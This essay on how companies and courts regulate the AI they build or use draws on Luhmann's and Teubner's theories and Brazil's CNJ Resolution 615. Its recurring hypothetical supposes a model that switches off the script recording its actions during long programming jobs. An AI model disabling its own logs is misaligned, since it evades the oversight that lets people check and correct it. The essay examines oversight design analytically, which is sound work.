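# Limits of institutions regulating the AI systems they build and use

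## What it means for an institution to regulate its own AI

An institution regulates its own artificial intelligence when it sets or applies the rules for a system that it also builds or uses. Companies, courts and government agencies all do this. A company that trains a large AI model may write a safety policy, test the model against it, and decide from its own results whether to release the model. A court can be in a similar position with a more modest tool, such as a program that drafts text for judges. Under the Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), which governs AI in Brazil's judiciary, the court that develops or buys such a tool makes the first assessment of its risk.

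The company has competitors and earns money when the model goes on sale, while the court has no rivals, and constitutions often deliberately protect courts from outside interference. But in both cases, the body that wants the system also has a large say in whether it is acceptable.

Self-regulation means that the body that builds or uses a system also sets or applies the rules for it. Self-certification is a narrower term for when a body declares that its system meets a rule without an outside examiner checking first. The rule may come from elsewhere, so a company can certify itself under a statute it did not write. An external check exists when a body that the regulated institution does not appoint, pay or overrule performs at least one of the functions of regulation. An auditor whom the company hires does not meet these conditions, even if honest, because the company pays the auditor and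 can hire someone else next year. Whether a check is external also depends on how one defines the institution. A national committee of judges, for example, is outside any single court but inside the judiciary.

### The five functions

According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulation's Four Core Components* (2012), every regulatory instrument has a regulator, a target, a type of command and a type of consequence. These components adequately describe a rule, but regulating AI also involves several steps between the command and the consequence, because nobody can tell whether a model meets a standard just by looking at it. Any scheme therefore has to assign five functions to somebody: writing the rule, classifying the system, producing the evidence, judging compliance and imposing a consequence.

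A hypothetical company sells software that ranks job applicants. At first it follows only its own policy. Then a legislature passes a law that sets standards for "high-risk" software, lets companies classify and certify their own products, and allows a regulator to fine violators.

| Function | What the work is | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | Setting the standard | Company | Legislature |
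| Classifying the system | Deciding which rules apply, and how strictly | Company | Company |
| Producing the evidence | Running tests and keeping records | Company | Company |
| Judging compliance | Deciding whether the evidence meets the standard | Company | Company, by signed declaration |
| Imposing a consequence | Fining, restricting or withdrawing | Company | Regulator |

Under the new scheme, outsiders set the standards and a regulator can impose fines, but the company classifies its own software. If the company classifies it as low-risk, the standards never apply, and the regulator can't use its power to fine until somebody disputes the classification. In the reverse arrangement, an outsider tests the product but has no influence over what happens next, so the tester can find a serious fault and the company can still release the product. Assessing a scheme therefore requires knowing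 which functions are external and what each depends on, as well as how many there are.

### The ordinary arguments

The most obvious argument for self-regulation is that the people who trained a model know what went into it, can run versions that outsiders never see, and are well placed to spot a fault early. Another is that self-regulation is faster and cheaper. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market advocacy group, argues in *Self-Regulation* that command-and-control rules suit fast-changing technology badly and that self-regulation spares governments from expanding enforcement. It also counts it as an advantage that regulators can sometimes avoid proposing a rule, taking public comment, and weighing costs and benefits. But skipping public comment removes one of the points at which the people a system affects can object before anyone uses it on them.

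The argument that an institution should regulate its own AI to protect its independence applies mainly to courts. A ministry that could approve or forbid judges' software would have influence over their work, and the Brazilian resolution cites the autonomy of the courts among its reasons. The argument is weaker for a company, because nobody's right to a fair hearing depends on the company being free from outside inspection.

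When an institution regulates its own AI, the managers who judge whether a model is safe may have a conflict of interest, because they could lose money or their lead over a competitor if they find that it is not. Sanctions are another weak point, because an institution that catches itself breaking a rule has to punish itself, and if it also wrote the rule, it can change the rule instead.

An institution that performs every regulatory function itself can still face outside pressure. In testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on Do Not Track, an effort to let people refuse tracking on the web, the law professor Peter Swire said that the threat of government regulation spurs companies to adopt self-regulation. He returned there to his paper *Markets, Self-Regulation, and Government Enforcement in the Protection of Personal Information*, written for a 1997 government conference. He also warned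 that policy makers would be tempted to turn to other issues once self-regulatory efforts were complete. If he is right, a voluntary scheme may be strongest while legislators are still watching, so its early record may be a poor guide to how it will perform later.

*Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation*, by Coglianese and Mendelson, examines how the strengths and weaknesses of self-regulation change with policy conditions. That approach seems right, especially for the argument that makers should regulate their own AI because they understand it best. The argument is strong for a new kind of model that only its makers understand, but rather weak for a routine product that any competent laboratory could test.

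### Communications and codes

The conflict-of-interest objection applies to an institution that could see the problem but has reasons to ignore it. Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998), a German sociologist at Bielefeld University, raised a different difficulty that also affects institutions that do look for the problem. He developed it as part of a general theory of society, which he applied to environmental danger in a 1986 book.

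One example can illustrate most of the theory's difficult vocabulary. Suppose a tester at an AI company finds that a new model, when left alone on long programming jobs, sometimes switches off the script that records its actions. With release three weeks away, she writes a memo recommending that the company hold the model back until somebody understands why it does this.

In Luhmann's theory, social systems consist only of communications. His *Ecological Communication* places human beings outside social systems, in their environment. Until the tester writes her memo, then, her worry is a fact about her but not part of the company as a social system. Ziemann (2011) draws the same conclusion about environmental problems, writing that an awareness which nobody communicates is socially irrelevant, "even non-existent".

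The memo's meaning also depends on how its recipient understands it. Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito (2021) explain in *Unlocking Luhmann*, a glossary of the theory, that a communication combines information, somebody's utterance of it, and an understanding of the difference between the two. A mistaken understanding still completes the communication. If the tester's manager reads the memo as the tester's attempt to protect herself from blame, the company proceeds from that reading.

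The possible readings depend on what Luhmann called codes. He held that modern society has divided into systems that each handle one function, and that the most important of these sort everything they deal with by a code, a pair of opposed values. Law uses legal/illegal, science true/untrue, and the economy payment/non-payment. A code has no third value, and it does not determine which of its two values to assign. The criteria for that are what Luhmann called programs, such as norms and procedures in law and prices in the economy. Anything outside the economy therefore enters it only as a price or a change of price, or as Baraldi and colleagues put it, "Problems appear as costs".

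Each group in the company reads the memo differently. The finance department sees a delay that would mean lost sales. The lawyers see a liability, because a plaintiff might obtain the memo and use it to prove that the company knew. Researchers want to know whether the finding is true and whether they can reproduce it. *Mind the Gap!* (Keenan and Sokol, 2023), which applies Luhmann to the problem of explaining AI decisions, describes how people understand the legal implications of an unexpected event in one way and its economic, political and scientific implications in others. None of the readings inside the company is stupid or dishonest, but the codes behind them have no value for "dangerous".

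According to Pratschke and Di Stasi's (2019) reading notes on his book, Luhmann held that a third value such as suffering can reappear in law, but only to help guide the choice between legal and illegal. The danger the tester found therefore starts to count in law once a norm forbids the release of models that disable their own logs, and in the economy once, for example, an insurer charges more to cover such models.

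Applying the theory to a company takes another step, because a company is not the economy. Luhmann treated companies and other institutions as organisations, a type of social system whose basic elements are decisions. According to Baraldi and colleagues, an organisation's programs, its channels of communication and the people in its posts limit which decisions it can reach. The tester's memo is more likely to influence a decision if the release policy already includes a limit on tampering with logs, if the memo reaches someone who can stop the release, and if colleagues respect her judgement. Otherwise it may circulate for weeks without becoming a premise of any decision.

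### Closure and coupling

Operational closure is Luhmann's thesis that a social system produces its operations only from its own earlier operations. He adapted the idea from biology, where an organism takes in material from outside but makes new cells only through its own internal processes. In the same way, a company's decision on a memo builds on its earlier decisions about budgets, launch dates and acceptable test scores.

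A closed system still depends on its environment, and events there can disturb it, or "irritate" it in Luhmann's term. But the system cannot take in information ready-made, because its own structures determine which events it registers and what it registers them as.

This holds for outside regulators as much as for worried employees. If a government agency writes to the company about the logging problem, staff will translate the agency's concern into a compliance cost, a legal exposure or a change to the schedule. An external check therefore does not avoid closure. Gunther Teubner, a German legal theorist who took up these ideas, argued in *Autopoiesis in Law and Society* that legal formalism cannot deal satisfactorily with the self-reference of other social systems. He proposed reflexive law, which shapes an institution's procedures for regulating itself rather than prescribing outcomes.

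In *Operational Closure and Structural Coupling* (1992) and elsewhere, Luhmann uses structural coupling to explain how a court can make a company pay even if law and the economy are closed systems. A structural coupling is a lasting link through which one closed system regularly disturbs another. Contracts couple law and the economy. Signing one is both a legal and an economic act, after which lawyers deal with the obligations and accountants with the payments. Taxes couple politics and the economy. Keenan and Sokol add that couplings make the disturbance predictable because they narrow the ways each system can respond to the other.

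Suppose the AI company has already sold early access to a bank, under a contract that promises a complete record of what the model does. The tester's memo now describes a likely breach and a possible refund. The contract gives the finding a definite meaning in both the legal and the economic code, even though the model hasn't changed and nobody has become more conscientious.

### Blind spots and bad motives

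In this theory, observation means using a distinction to mark one side of it, which does not require eyes or a mind. Every distinction brings some things into view and leaves others out, and it cannot usefully be applied to itself. One can use the distinction between legal and illegal to sort contracts and crimes, but not to decide whether that distinction is itself legal. Baraldi and colleagues call the distinction in use the observer's blind spot. Seeing it requires second-order observation, which means observing how another observer draws distinctions.

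Suppose a company's release committee asks whether logging failures exceed the limit in its safety policy. Even a careful and correct answer would not show whether the limit measures the right thing. To find that out, someone has to consider what other questions the committee could have asked.

Someone who sees an institution's blind spots may work inside it. Luhmann allowed for self-observation, and a second committee could well review a company's AI policy. Its view will be partial, because it too must rely on some distinction, and its findings have to connect with the rest of what the company does. Outsiders have blind spots too, and no observer sees everything.

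Baraldi and colleagues argue that self-observation inevitably influences what a system does next, because it is one of the system's own operations. An outside observer can never know whether an observation has had any effect, or what effect. This complicates any simple preference for outsiders. For AI, the likely result is a trade-off: an internal reviewer can influence the company but has probably absorbed its way of classifying things, while an outside inspector brings other distinctions that may not affect what the company does.

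Luhmann's account applies just as well to an institution full of sincere, hard-working people, so using it here does not accuse anyone of bad faith. He did not attribute ecological danger only to "an insufficient feeling of responsibility", a phrase Pratschke and Di Stasi quote from his introduction.

Penalties, disclosure duties and protection for employees who speak out are sensible remedies when an institution conceals a problem. They do much less when the institution has a blind spot, because people cannot disclose problems that their categories keep them from noticing. A reviewer who uses different categories might notice them, even if that reviewer is friendly to the institution and has no formal powers.

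The two failures should also leave different records. A company that hides or rewrites the tester's memo gives evidence of motive. If the company instead files the memo, estimates the cost of the delay, takes legal advice and releases the model on schedule with every form complete, that looks more like Luhmann's case. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because financial interest can influence which distinctions an institution adopts, and a limit set too loosely by honest mistake looks the same as one set too loosely on purpose.

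Luhmann's theory also has a weakness here, because almost any failure fits it after the event and it offers no estimate of how often self-regulation goes wrong. *Beyond Ecological Crisis*, an essay on what Luhmann has to offer environmentalists, claims only that his theory can neither contribute to their movement's success nor cause its failure. Similarly, if Luhmann is right, every institution misses something when it examines its own AI systems, but the theory doesn't establish whether what it misses is important.

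## Reflexive law and the dispute over what it can achieve

A legislature that wants a company to behave differently can change the law, but if Luhmann is right, it cannot control how the company interprets the change. Teubner designed reflexive law to work within that limit by focusing on procedures. For example, a statute might require a company to assess its own AI system and keep records, without dictating what the assessment concludes.

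### From outcomes to procedures

Teubner distinguished formal, substantive and reflexive law in *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law* (1983). Formal law, which the sociologist Max Weber had described as typical of modern states, sets general rules and leaves people to pursue their own ends within them. Substantive law, which came with the welfare state, directs behaviour towards a result the legislature has chosen. Reflexive law also intervenes deliberately, but only to settle who takes part in a decision, by what procedure and with what powers, and to correct those arrangements when they work badly.

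In a contract dispute under formal law, a court asks whether the parties really agreed and ignores the effects of their bargain. Under substantive law, legislatures and courts set or alter the terms. Reflexive law tries to equalise bargaining power and make the parties take account of outsiders, then lets them agree on whatever terms they like. For software that ranks job applicants, formal law would enforce the sales contract, substantive law might set a maximum error rate, and reflexive law might require the vendor to create a review panel that includes applicants.

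Teubner's case against relying on substantive law combines the ideas of two German theorists who usually disagreed. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that social and economic processes are too dense and contradictory for the models that officials use to control them. Luhmann held that each of society's systems has become so complex internally that no system or combination of systems could develop the capacity to control the rest. If so, no central authority can reconcile the economy, science and politics, and each has to restrain itself enough to remain compatible with the others. Teubner also took from Habermas the idea that such restraint needs procedures in which people can argue. He valued wider participation mainly as a way to make organisations sensitive to the harm they do to others while pursuing their own goals.

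Teubner's best example is collective bargaining. The law shapes how unions and employers organise, sets the procedure and widens or narrows each side's powers, but leaves the wage to them. Similar efforts in consumer protection had gone less well, and Teubner wrote that the strategy necessarily fails where attempts to equalise power and information do not succeed. This is a serious obstacle for AI, because a developer usually knows far more about its model than a regulator or anyone on a review panel. In such cases, he wanted judges to apply broad standards such as good faith to imitate the result that a working procedure might have reached. He admitted that this could easily turn into mere moralising. He also called his overall conclusion hypothetical and said that it needed strong empirical testing.

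### The regulatory trilemma

The 1983 article already describes three ways substantive law can fail, which Teubner later called the "regulatory trilemma". People in the regulated field may ignore the law. The law may take effect but damage the field. Teubner saw this danger in education and welfare, where legal programmes followed criteria poorly suited to the life they regulated. Or the law may damage itself, because judges who adopt the reasoning of scientists, moralists and politicians lose their own without gaining another.

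Suppose a statute forbids hiring software from rejecting more than one in twenty qualified applicants. Vendors might relabel their rankings as informal advice and carry on as before. Or they might comply by passing almost everybody, which would make the software useless to employers. Or courts might have to decide who counts as qualified, defer to whichever statistician seemed most convincing, and issue rulings that gave nobody a way to predict the next one.

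These are real dangers, but a list of failures does not prove that failure is inevitable. A ban on lead in petrol is about as direct as law can be, and when governments imposed one, refiners removed the lead without ruining the fuel industry or the courts. Teubner could answer that a rule succeeds when it fits the workings of both the law and the regulated field. That is plausible but hard to apply, because people usually learn whether a rule fits by trying it. Reflexive law can also fail in the same ways. A company can ignore its review panel, the panel can delay harmless work, and courts can get stuck in disputes over whether the panel's members were independent enough.

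### Luhmann's objection

Luhmann did not think his theory supported reflexive law. In 1992 he argued that the law could at most become more reflective about itself. A court can rule that a company failed to consult its panel and can redefine what counts as consultation. But the company still decides whether to listen to the panel, and the court's definition may not affect that decision.

He also worried about the strain on law. In his account, law keeps certain expectations stable even when people violate them. For example, a tenant whose landlord breaks the lease still has a right to the flat. If courts revised rights whenever a regulatory experiment went badly, people would no longer know what they could count on.

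Teubner had already conceded much of this. His 1984 article *Autopoiesis in Law and Society* describes regulation as an outside stimulus to internal processes that no outsider can, in principle, control. He compared law and the systems it regulates to black boxes, whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but not their inner workings. A regulator might notice that a company reports accidents promptly when the fine for late reports is high and slowly when it is low. The regulator can use that pattern without knowing how the company makes its decisions.

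Teubner then made the bolder claim that a single communication can belong to law and to another system at the same time, so that the two interfere with each other. According to Elmauer and Kroschinsky's (2025) survey of his work, *A teoria crítica dos sistemas de Gunther Teubner*, this directly conflicted with Luhmann's position. Habermas objected that the systems would then not be closed. Elmauer and Kroschinsky think he overlooked the temporary couplings through which closed systems interact, but they say Habermas's criticism led Teubner to change his position considerably.

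Luhmann's objection rules out any promise that a legislature can choose a procedure and know what it will produce. But it leaves open whether procedures make a difference, and Luhmann himself held that contracts and taxes allow one system to disturb another regularly. Once Teubner had given up direct control, he and Luhmann mostly disagreed about how much a well-chosen procedure raises the chance of a better decision. Theory can't settle that question because the answer depends on the procedure and the institution, which researchers have to study directly.

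### The quarrel over evolution

Teubner had also presented reflexive law as a new stage in legal evolution that might become the dominant form of law. Blankenburg (1984), in *The Poverty of Evolutionism*, replied that legal history looks more like a cycle in which attempts at formality are repeatedly followed by returns to substance. Even Bernhard Windscheid, a nineteenth-century German jurist whom later writers treated as a pure formalist, had told interpreters to consider the value of the outcome. Law had also withdrawn from some areas of life while advancing in others. For example, many countries had loosened their regulation of sexual behaviour, and no-fault divorce had made evidence of guilt irrelevant.

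Blankenburg's best counterexample comes from Prussia. In 1780 Frederick the Great ordered a code so precise that whole groups of advocates would become unnecessary. The Prussian General Law that followed left much to other powers. It reinforced the privileges of the guilds and treated the gentry's traditional rule over the rural population as local public law. Blankenburg argued that this was reflexive law by Teubner's criteria, about two centuries before Teubner described it. Between 1807 and 1821, jurists and administrators then exploited the looseness of royal programmes and edicts to reshape the law in their own interest. The episode shows a risk in letting institutions regulate themselves, since a state that delegates rule-making to those who already hold power may simply strengthen them.

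Blankenburg added that new procedures had historically supplemented existing regulation rather than replaced it. If reflexive law was spreading, he thought, areas that had previously had little regulation were getting more.

In his reply, *Autopoiesis in Law and Society*, Teubner said he meant evolution in a weaker sense, in which legal ideas vary, some survive, and nothing guarantees progress. He called it trivial that law had always contained procedures, and said the hard question was which procedures suit highly autonomous social systems. He also denied having promised less law, and said he expected legalisation to continue.

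Blankenburg's argument about the history is stronger than Teubner's. Once Teubner had given up the claim that law evolves by necessity and in a set direction, he had little basis for suggesting that modern law was heading towards reflexive law. His proposal does not depend on that suggestion, though, since a procedure may be worth adopting whether or not law is developing towards it. The two also agreed more than the tone of their exchange suggests, because neither expected procedural rules to eliminate other rules. Teubner's work does not support the idea that self-regulation is a way to have less regulation.

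### Self-regulation with a threat behind it

Other scholars of regulation arrived at similar designs with less theory. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes rules for its own circumstances and submits them to a public agency, which approves them or sends them back. The company runs its own compliance unit, whose head must tell the agency if management overrules the unit's findings. The agency's inspectors mainly check that the unit is doing its job. The state can punish a company that breaks its approved rules.

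In 2003, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described a related approach, management-based regulation, in which a regulator requires a company to identify its hazards and plan how to control them, rather than specifying its equipment or measuring the harm that results. They argued that this approach suits industries in which companies differ greatly and regulators cannot easily measure results, which seems to describe advanced AI. But a regulator who cannot measure results will also struggle to judge whether a well-written plan would control the hazards.

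Julia Black, a British legal scholar, was wary of treating self-regulation as separate from the state. She argued that governments and companies depend on each other because neither has all the knowledge or power that regulation requires. She also classified self-regulation by its relation to government, calling it "coerced" when an industry writes its own rules for fear that the government will otherwise legislate. Such rules may look entirely voluntary on paper.

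The most important difference from Teubner concerns sanctions. Teubner wanted effective internal controls to replace outside intervention. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that regulators persuade more successfully when they can escalate to fines, prosecution and finally the loss of a licence. In their scheme, the company drafts the rule and gathers most of the evidence, but outsiders approve the rule and impose the consequence. This design is more convincing for a company with strong reasons to cut corners, because it does not rely on internal procedures working without outside oversight.

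All of these approaches face a paradox that the legal scholar Oren Perez set out in 2011. They are based on the premise that regulators know too little to prescribe the right outcome, but regulators need a great deal of knowledge to put them into practice. To run enforced self-regulation, for example, an agency must be able to recognise a good set of rules, tell cooperation from pretence and judge when to escalate, which may be no easier than writing the rules itself. Perez recast this as a problem of second-order reflexivity, in which regulators and scholars examine the assumptions behind their methods. That is sensible advice, although they will still rely on other assumptions when they do this.

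### Who checks the last checker

A body that writes its own rules can also change, reinterpret or waive them, and better knowledge would not solve this problem. Suppose a company's policy forbids the release of any model that scores above a set limit on a test for dangerous abilities. When a new model exceeds the limit, the company can raise the limit, decide that this run of the test does not count, or grant itself an exception, and still truthfully report that it followed its policy. It could add a rule requiring six months' notice before limits change, but it could amend that rule too.

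Legal systems have the same difficulty at their foundations. Lawyers usually picture law as a hierarchy, in which a judgment gets its validity from a statute and the statute from a constitution. Teubner (1997) argued in *The King's Many Bodies* that the hierarchy is a circle, because making rules and applying them each validate the other. The title plays on an old legal fiction that the king had an immortal body as well as a mortal one, which gave the law a permanent source above it. Constitutional democracies have an equivalent, since lawyers there leave the question of what makes law valid to politics, where democracy is supposed to answer it.

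The question also arises on a smaller scale, with contracts and organisations. Teubner wrote that for a long time the nation state validated them from outside, replacing their self-validation, so a contract bound its parties because national law recognised it. He thought globalisation had broken this arrangement. Multinational companies now write contracts that are subject to neither national courts nor national law, and they send their disputes to private arbitrators, so the contract has to be the source of its own authority. He saw related developments in the internal rules of multinationals, in technical standards and in professional self-regulation.

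Teubner was not writing about AI, but a voluntary AI safety policy resembles these cases, since it binds the company only because the company adopted it. That changes if a legislature makes the policy enforceable or a court treats it as a promise to customers.

A system can work even if it is circular. Teubner observed that critics had been exposing the circularity of law for generations and that lawyers had carried on as before. He thought the hierarchy gave way only when legal practice changed. Discovering a circle in an institution that regulates itself is therefore not very damaging, and who belongs to the circle matters more.

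Adding reviewers does not remove the difficulty. If an audit team reviews the release committee, someone has to review the audit team, and so on. The chain could in theory continue forever, but in practice it either ends at an apex body (an institution with no superior in its own hierarchy, such as a supreme court) or leads back to someone already in it.

Constitutional government is roughly a chain of checks that leads back on itself. Parliament makes the laws that courts apply, in many countries the government helps to choose the judges, and voters can remove the government. Ideally, no participant can both rewrite a rule and judge its own compliance with it. A chief executive who appoints the committee that reviews the chief executive's decisions also creates a circular chain, but one person controls it. An external check cannot end the regress, but it can ensure that at least one person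 in the chain does not owe their job to the people they are checking.

### Change under pressure

An institution that can rewrite its own limits needs some reason to keep them. Teubner (2011) offers one in *A Constitutional Moment?*, an essay on the global financial crisis. Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, had confessed to "shocked disbelief" that lenders had failed to protect their own shareholders. Teubner put less weight on bankers' greed than on a compulsion to grow, which resembles addiction but arises from chains of transactions rather than anyone's psychology. Commercial banks create money when they lend, which raises expectations of profit that only more growth and lending can satisfy. Even people who dislike this system largely have to take part in it or leave.

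Teubner doubted that governments could cure this with outside rules such as bans on bonuses, taxes on transactions or higher capital requirements. He quoted an Italian proverb, *fatta la legge, trovato l'inganno*, which means roughly that every new law comes with a loophole. He thought the "inner constitution" of finance, the basic rules by which it operates, had to change. One of his examples was a reform that would stop commercial banks from creating money. He expected the financial system to transform itself only when a catastrophe was beginning and forces in society put it under intense pressure, a moment he compared to an addict's "hitting the bottom".

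*The Financial Crisis in Constitutional Perspective* (2015), a review of the book that contains the essay, describes the essay as an account of how systems transform themselves autonomously. This is partly right, because in Teubner's view the new rules have to take hold inside the system. But the pressure to change comes from outside, which gives systems theory an argument for external checks. Outsiders may understand an institution too poorly to write its rules well, and the institution will translate whatever they tell it into its own terms, but they can still make it hard for the institution to stay as it is. On this argument, outsiders' ability to impose consequences matters more than their advice.

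The support for the thesis is fairly thin. Teubner relied mainly on one crisis and an analogy, and he gave no measure of how much pressure is enough, so any failure to change can be explained by saying that the system had not yet hit the bottom. His example has not helped him either. In 2018, about three quarters of Swiss voters rejected a reform that would have stopped commercial banks from creating money, so a severe crisis evidently does not guarantee the inner change he had in mind.

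It is easier to defend the more modest claim that institutions seldom accept burdensome limits on themselves unless someone outside can make refusing worse for them. For AI, this is also a reason to prefer a permanent regulator to public outcry, since pressure that builds only after a catastrophe has begun may come too late.

### Discretion and measurement

Writers have recently begun to apply the theory to AI, though mostly to other questions. *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026) criticises the idea, from Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie's *The Legal Singularity* (2023), that software could one day give an instant and just answer to practically any legal question. Markou argues that discretion would remain in law but move to whoever decides which features to measure, which data to train on, where to set thresholds and how to handle exceptions. Those choices determine which events the law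 can take into account, and people cannot easily contest them in court because they do not look like legal questions. The legal system would remain closed but become less responsive.

Markou also uses Luhmann's distinction between cognitive and normative expectations. People revise a cognitive expectation, such as a weather forecast, when events contradict it, but they keep a normative expectation even when someone violates it, so a theft leads to a prosecution rather than a new rule about stealing. Appeals, argument and delay let courts keep a norm after someone breaks it, and revise it deliberately when necessary. Markou calls these features "structured friction" and argues that a system of instant, constantly updated directives would lose them.

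The paper does not discuss developers who regulate themselves, so applying it to them extends its argument. But a company that chooses its own safety tests and decides which score counts as dangerous has the kind of discretion that Markou describes. If the company raises a safety limit whenever a new model is about to exceed it, the limit no longer works as a norm and only forecasts what the model will do. The company could have good reasons for changing a limit, such as evidence that the old test measured the wrong thing. A slow and public amendment procedure would help outsiders tell whether a limit was changed for a reason like that or just to accommodate a new model.

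Markou also draws on *Societal Constitutionalism*, a later work by Teubner and Angelo Golia. They look for constitutional strategies that increase social systems' capacity to limit themselves, which continues Teubner's 1983 project on a larger scale.

Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, considered Luhmann's theory as a basis for governing large networks of autonomous AI agents but preferred the work of an earlier sociologist, Talcott Parsons. Ruan objected that Luhmann's theory lacks a structure of accountability between an agent and the person or body it acts for. The objection is fair, because the theory can help explain why a company overlooked a danger but is little help in deciding who should answer for it.

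### Three expectations for AI

The theory suggests some predictions about what should happen when institutions regulate their own AI. None of these predictions comes from Luhmann, Teubner or Markou. They also apply the theory to individual companies and courts, although it mostly concerns whole systems such as law and the economy. Each prediction therefore needs a result that would count against it.

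An institution that assesses its own AI system can be expected to describe the risks in its own terms. A company would describe a dangerous tendency in its model as a test score, a legal exposure or a threat to the launch date. A court would describe a drafting program's errors as a matter of procedure or judicial duty. Dangers that fit none of the institution's categories would appear in the assessment late or not at all. One can test this by comparing a self-assessment with what outsiders find in the same system. The expectation would be wrong if institutions regularly reported dangers that their rules, budgets and liabilities gave them no reason to notice.

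The same comparison can help separate Luhmann's explanation from plain self-interest. A self-interested institution leaves out risks that would harm it to admit, while one with a blind spot also leaves out risks it could report without harm, and perhaps some it would benefit from reporting.

Institutions are also likely to follow required procedures in form without letting them much affect decisions. Reflexive law can require a company to hold a review, and a court can verify that the review took place, but the review's influence depends on the company's other decisions. Complete records are therefore weak evidence that reviews matter, and a count of how often a review delayed a release, changed a design or led the company to withdraw a tool is more informative. Even a long run of approvals is ambiguous, because the systems may have been safe to begin with. The clearest cases are those where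 outsiders have independently established a fault and we can see how the institution's own procedure dealt with it. If such procedures often changed decisions against the institution's own interests, that would be good evidence for Teubner's original hopes and against the prediction that institutions comply mainly in form.

Finally, the limits that institutions set for themselves should hold while outside pressure lasts and weaken when it fades. This follows from Teubner's essay on the financial crisis and fits Swire's warning about policy makers who lose interest. Timing would be evidence for it, for example if an institution loosened a limit soon after a bill failed, a lawsuit ended or a large customer stopped asking questions. Anyone testing this has to define pressure before looking at the outcome, or the prediction becomes true by definition. An institution that kept an expensive limit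 for years after legislators, courts and customers had lost interest would be strong evidence against this prediction. For companies, a rival's new model is also outside pressure, but it usually pushes towards looser limits.

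## Brazil's courts write and check their own AI rules

Brazil's judiciary is a well-documented example of an institution that regulates its own AI. It publishes its rules, the minutes of its AI committee and surveys of its courts. Its judges have strong reasons to want the technology. In *Brazilian Choices in Regulating Generative AI*, the federal judge Isabella Ferrari puts the backlog at 80 million pending cases and a judge's average output at nine decisions per working day. Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a judge in São Paulo, told Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, that he had moved to a civil court, where the work was very repetitive and its volume "absurd", only because he was willing to explore AI. He also said he constantly reminds his team to check everything.

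### Rules without a statute

A 2004 constitutional amendment created the National Council of Justice (CNJ, from its Portuguese initials) to supervise court administration and judges' professional conduct. The president of the Supreme Federal Court heads the Council, although the Council has no authority over that court. Nine of its fifteen members are judges. The others are two prosecutors, two lawyers and two citizens whom Congress chooses.

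The Council did not need a new law to regulate AI in the courts, because the constitution already lets it issue regulations within its remit. In 2008 the Supreme Federal Court upheld the Council's ban on nepotism in the courts, which confirmed that a Council resolution could bind judges without a statute. Ferrari considers this an advantage for regulating AI, since the Council can update a resolution much faster than Congress can amend a law. But the Council can also loosen a resolution just as fast, without a vote in Congress.

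Ramos (2026), in *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial*, says the Council's mixed membership removes any risk that the judiciary would regulate in its own interest. That seems too strong, since judges hold nine of the fifteen votes, though the other six members make the Council more independent of the judiciary than a committee of judges would be.

Ramos also asks how far a resolution can bind judges, who are independent when they decide cases. The Council can tell a court which software to buy, because that is administration, but it can't tell a judge how to weigh a witness's testimony. A program that drafts judgments falls between the two, which helps explain why Brazil's rules set firm requirements for what courts must record but only tentative ones for what judges must reveal.

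### Three resolutions

The Council issued its first AI rules, Resolution 332, in August 2020. It wrote them mainly for software that helped courts manage cases, and Ferrari describes them as rules for predictive tools. Judges then began to use chatbots. Some had subscribed privately, found them useful and started using them on their cases before any rule covered this.

The Council set up a working group in November 2023, took suggestions at a three-day public hearing in September 2024, and approved new rules in February 2025. The rules, available in English as CNJ's *Resolution No. 615/2025* (2025), revoke Resolution 332 and cover generative AI. The official gazette published the Portuguese text, CNJ's *Resolução Nº 615* (2025), on 14 March 2025. Resolution 615 took effect 120 days later, in mid-July, but courts had twelve months from publication, until mid-March 2026, to adapt existing projects.

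The Council amended the rules days later, on 25 March 2026. CNJ's *Resolução Nº 674* (2026) changes only the membership of the national AI committee that helps the Council apply Resolution 615. The committee now includes three Council members instead of two, and one of the three must be the member in charge of personal data. The text no longer fixes the committee's total size. The adaptation period and the rules on risk, audits and disclosure stay the same.

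### Who decides what

The Council writes the main rules, and the committee works out the details. Under the Portuguese CNJ text, the committee must set the criteria for rating a system's risk, after hearing from courts, developers and civil society. The English translation uses "may", which makes the duty look optional.

Each court then rates its own systems. An annex to the resolution lists high-risk and low-risk uses. A court with a high-risk system has to register it before development begins, keep automatic records of its operation, submit it to regular audits and publish the findings of an algorithmic impact assessment, a continuing study of the system's effects on fundamental rights. A court with a low-risk system only has to register some basic information before putting it into use and review the system periodically.

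The annex classifies a system as high-risk if it forms conclusive judgments about how the law applies to particular facts. It classifies a system as low-risk if it produces supporting text for judicial acts, even on the merits of a case, provided that the judge supervises and finalises the document. If a court builds a program that reads a case file, finds relevant precedents and drafts a judgment, it could plausibly describe the program either way. The judge's supervision does little to separate the two categories, because the resolution already forbids any system whose output a human cannot review.

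It can also be unclear what the court is rating. ChatJT, a generative tool for Brazil's labour courts, lets judges and staff build their own assistants. By November 2025, eight months after its launch, they had built nearly 17,000, according to Ferrari. One assistant might tidy up headnotes and another might weigh evidence, a use the annex counts as high-risk, so a single rating for the platform would be little guide to the risk of either.

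The committee can change a court's rating, on its own initiative or on request, and can order an impact assessment. This is the scheme's most important check on classification. But the committee's internal rules, CNJ's *Portaria Presidência Nº 166* (2026), make it harder to raise a rating than to lower one. Raising a rating takes an absolute majority of all voting members, while most other decisions need only a majority of those present. If the committee had eleven voting members and six attended, four could lower a rating, but all six would have to agree to raise one. Ordering an impact assessment that restricts a court's autonomy also takes an absolute majority.

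Members of the Council, judges, Council staff and representatives of the judges' training schools vote on the committee. Representatives of the bar association, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society may speak but not vote. The 2025 text gave eighteen places, counting alternates, to voting categories and eight to non-voting ones, and the 2026 amendment added another voting place. The president of the Council makes the final choice of members in every category, including the outsiders. The committee only advises, since the full Council can change its decisions or take over a matter.

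The courts also produce most of the evidence. Each court carries out the impact assessments of its own high-risk systems, with public participation "whenever possible". It also monitors its own tools and must report to the committee within 72 hours any incident that harms operations, data security or services. All this information is supposed to be collected in Sinapses, a national platform where courts register their AI projects and the public can consult a catalogue of them. The bar, prosecutors and public defenders are entitled to see audit and monitoring reports, but this helps them only if the courts have written the reports.

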